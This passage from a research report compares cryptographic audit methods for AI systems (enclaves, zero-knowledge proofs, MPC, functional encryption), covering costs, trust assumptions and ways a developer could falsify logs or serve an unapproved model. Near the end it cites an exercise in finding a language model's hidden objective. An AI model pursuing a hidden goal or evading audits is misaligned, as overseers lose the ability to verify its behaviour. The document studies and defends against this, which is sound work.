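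Enclaves are fast. In published tests on image-recognition networks, collected in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), computation in an enclave took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as an unprotected run. However, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip, or an attack that reads secrets from its physical behaviour, could both expose the log and falsify the answer. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to forge attestations before auditors rely on them.

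Attestation also does not show whether the input was true. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The enclave signs a record that includes a hash of the original application, so an applicant can check that nobody altered it before the model read it. This check works because the applicant has the original. In an audit of deployment logs, only the developer has the complete original, and if it relabelled 40 sessions, the enclave would still compute 10 from the altered log.

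### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check the developer's answer mathematically, without trusting the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its log, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. When the auditor asks for the number of blocked and escalated sessions, the developer answers "50" and attaches a proof that this is the correct count for the committed log. Anyone can check the proof, including a reader of the audit report.

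The developer can run any well-defined calculation, and the auditor learns only the result. Revoking access is easy because the auditor never had a key. But the auditor can't compute anything alone, so the developer can end the audit by no longer answering.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* applied this idea to training data in 2024 with a system called ZKAudit. In the first stage, the developer commits to its dataset and finished model, and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. In the second, an auditor chooses a question about the data or the model, and the developer answers it and proves the answer is correct.

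ZKAudit's first stage requires a developer to prove that its dataset produced the committed model. Functional encryption does not, so a developer that trained on a copyrighted book could hide this by removing the book before encrypting the dataset. With ZKAudit, it would have to prove that the remaining data produced the model, which is false. The auditor still has to check that the committed model is the one customers use. No comparable proof exists for a deployment log, because no later calculation depends on the log being complete.

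ZKAudit worked on small models: an image classifier, MobileNet v2, with up to about 3.5 million parameters, and a simple recommender system. The cheapest proof of a training run that came within 1% of ordinary accuracy cost $282 in cloud computing. The audits themselves had these costs:

| Audit question | What the proof covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank an item lower than it should? | 600 samples, for an error of at most 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
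| The same, more precisely | 14,979 samples, for an error of at most 1 point | $10.59 |
| Did the developer train on a rightsholder's image? | Comparison with all 1,020 training images | $108 |
| How would different inputs have changed the recommendations? | Two full training runs | $8,456 |

The image comparison cost about 10 cents per training image. At that rate, checking a billion images would cost roughly $100 million, so the method was far from practical for the largest datasets. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the training data.

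Later systems handle much larger models, partly because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the training run and proves only how the finished model behaves. The auditor chooses test passages only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the model predicts those passages.

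A rightsholder could test how well a model predicts a passage from a book. Unusually good predictions suggest that the model has memorised the text, but they don't prove that the text was in the training data, because a model may also predict a passage well if the passage is full of stock phrases.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 48 to 328 seconds, depending on precision |
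| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One prediction by an image classifier | 3.5 million | 8 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Predictions on 512 tokens of text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The tests used different hardware. Liang and colleagues also timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer has to do it only once. Proving a complete training run for a large language model is not yet feasible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes work on proofs of training as only beginning to produce prototypes.

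Scaramuzza and colleagues focus on fitting such proofs into a company's routine. In their example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model. Their software helps the bank choose a proof system, stores the commitments and runs the steps in order. For a small credit model, a proof took about 0.7 seconds, while the prediction itself took about 7 millionths of a second. A bank can reduce the computing time by proving only a random sample of its predictions, but this gives the unproved predictions much weaker protection.

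They also describe a "deployment integrity" gap, in which a company could prove things about the approved model for years while serving customers a different one. One remedy is to have the running service hash each question and answer as it occurs and chain the hashes together. This would make it hard to delete embarrassing sessions from a deployment log later, though the developer could still omit sessions from the start or label them falsely.

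Labels that depend on human judgment cause a deeper problem. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general if the check relies on an outside source such as a doctor, a laboratory or the web. For example, a company may want to prove that its secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A cheat could pick a molecule at random and run the proof with invented test results. A customer who never asks the laboratory about that molecule couldn't distinguish this proof from an honest one. To catch the cheat, the customer has to ask about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

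The outside source can fix this by signing its answers. If independent reviewers read a developer's conversations and signed a label for each one, the developer could prove that 50 signed labels were "blocked or escalated" without showing the auditor any conversation. The auditor would have to trust the reviewers, who would see the full conversations. The same signatures could support a functional encryption scheme, but the developer would still need to prove that it had encrypted the signed labels.

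### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. For example, a developer could split its count of 42 blocked sessions into 100 and −58, and its count of 8 escalated sessions into 30 and −22. One server receives 100 and 30, and the other receives −58 and −22. The servers report totals of 130 and −80, which the auditor adds to get 50. In a real system, the developer splits each count using random numbers from a huge range, so neither server's shares reveal anything about the counts.

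The servers can add shares without talking to each other, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. In principle, they can compute any function this way. If they collude, they can read the data. An auditor could run one of the servers to make sure that at least one doesn't collude with the developer, but the developer could then fear that the other servers will collude with the auditor.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system designed for audits that nobody planned in advance. For example, several banks might train a credit model together without pooling their customers' records. If the model later rejects a customer unfairly, an auditor needs the training data, the model and the customer's application, but any party might supply a doctored version of its part.

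To prevent this, Arc issues a short cryptographic receipt during training, which ties the model to its training data. When a customer gets a prediction, the system adds it to the receipt, and the customer keeps the receipt. In an audit, the parties check that their inputs match the receipt before they compute anything. If someone sabotages the computation, the others can identify who did it. These guarantees hold as long as at least one of the computing parties is honest.

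Lycklama and colleagues report that Arc's input check is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods and needs up to a million times less data. These figures cover only the check, not the whole audit. Arc also has to be in place during training, so it can't audit existing models.

Running a large model with MPC is still slow. A later system, Priveri, takes 22 seconds to produce a single token with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to Scaramuzza and colleagues. Training is even more demanding, and *Trustless Audits* estimates that training a network with just eight layers, with protection against cheating parties, could require 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network charges. Counting labels is far easier because it is almost entirely addition.

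### A team that considered functional encryption and chose MPC

Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025) compared MPC with functional encryption while designing Synopsis, a system for journalists who study WhatsApp messages. Users donate their messages, and a journalist can ask how many of them resemble a given phrase without reading any. The software represents each message as a list of about 500 numbers, called an embedding, and two messages with similar meanings have a large inner product. The designers rejected inner-product functional encryption for three reasons, even though it seems ideal for this task.

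The first problem was that a functional key would reveal which messages matched, when the journalists needed only the number of matches. The second was that someone would have to hold the master secret key and promise not to collude with the servers. A system that depended on such a promise, they argued, was already a less efficient form of MPC.

The third reason was speed. They estimated that functional encryption would take about 10 seconds per message on an ordinary processor, or half a second on a graphics processor. In their own tests, one message took 650 milliseconds with homomorphic encryption and just under 1 millisecond with MPC. At 10 seconds per message, each question would take almost four days on their test collection of 34,024 messages. The finished system takes about 30 seconds.

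Only some of these objections apply to counting labels in a deployment log. The scheme for attribute-weighted sums can hide individual rows and reveal only a total. Speed is also much less of a problem, because the auditor decrypts one total instead of one result per message. For a million sessions, this takes at most about a million group multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. But a linear scheme can't test whether a message is similar enough to count as a match, so it still wouldn't work for the journalists' question. The objection about the master secret key applies in full.

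Synopsis can also limit how much a journalist learns by using a privacy budget, which a functional key doesn't have. It adds noise to each precise count, and each count uses up part of the budget. When the budget for a period runs out, the servers permanently delete the exact data for that period. The journalist can then ask only rougher questions about messages that donors randomised before sending.

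Xiao and colleagues tested the system on messages from public groups, and journalists already use a version restricted to such groups. Their work is the closest published case of a team choosing between these methods for a similar task, though it did not involve auditing an AI system.

### The methods side by side

| | Developer runs the query | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | MPC | Functional encryption |
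|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions allowed | Any | Any | Any, but large models are slow | Any, but large models are slow | Weighted sums, some quadratic functions |
| Control of scope | Developer approves each question | Both sides approve each program | Developer decides what to prove | Server operators approve each question | Key authority approves each key, which then works on many logs |
| Revocation | Close the account | Stop running programs for the auditor | Stop producing proofs | Servers stop answering | New keys or a special scheme; old keys still open saved copies |
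| Proof that the data are genuine | None | Shows which input the program used | Can tie training data to a model | Arc ties an audit to the original data and model | None in the basic schemes |
| Cost | Ordinary computing and staff time | Up to about twice ordinary computing | Seconds to minutes per proof; $108 for 1,020 images | About 30 seconds per question for 34,024 messages | Cheap for counts, but revocation can be expensive |
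| Use on real AI systems | Dailymotion's recommender | Trial with GPT-2 | Research prototypes | Research prototypes | No published case |

For a single developer and a trusted auditor, the methods in the first two columns look best. They allow more questions, make revocation easy and have already worked outside the laboratory. A zero-knowledge proof is preferable if the public must be able to check the answer. MPC makes most sense when several companies hold parts of the data.

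None of the five methods replaces an investigator who can explore the system freely. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a language model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### The record of functional encryption, and the case for it

No published AI audit or pilot appears to have used functional encryption, though a company or government may have tried it privately. The literature on AI audits mostly just lists it. Bluemke and colleagues did so in 2023, and *SoK* (Oualha, 2025) includes it in a survey of privacy technologies for AI. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* names the technologies behind PySyft as secure enclaves, MPC, zero-knowledge proofs, federated learning and differential privacy. Brundage and colleagues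 include larger trials with PySyft and zero-knowledge proofs of training among their research priorities.

Cryptographers see more promise in functional encryption. *Decentralized Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Inner-Product Functional Encryption* mentions data analysis, private machine learning and database queries as applications. *Leveraging Functional Encryption and Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Forecasting* (2025) uses an inner-product scheme in which a central body issues the keys. *SRFed* (2026) deals with federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, and has those parties create the functional key together instead of relying on a central body. It also avoids the slow search for a discrete logarithm at the end of decryption. These projects show that people are still improving the tools. *SRFed* is also designed to limit the damage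 from participants who deliberately submit harmful updates, but that is a different problem from a developer hiding sessions from an auditor.

A defender could also answer the charge that functional encryption is just inefficient MPC by pointing out that MPC servers have to be online for every question. With functional encryption, two bodies that split the master secret key have to act only when they issue a new key, and the auditor can then produce monthly figures for years without them. The developer doesn't need to run an enclave or produce proofs on request, and it can't tell when the auditor is using a key.

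Functional encryption would be most useful when many independent auditors want a few simple counts every month from logs in an archive that none of them controls. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators who work inside companies with a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Functional encryption suits the outside auditors better. Even for them, a developer could publish the same counts each month with a zero-knowledge proof, and no auditor would need a key. The remaining advantage of functional encryption is that auditors could choose new weighted sums later without the developer's help, provided the key authority agreed.
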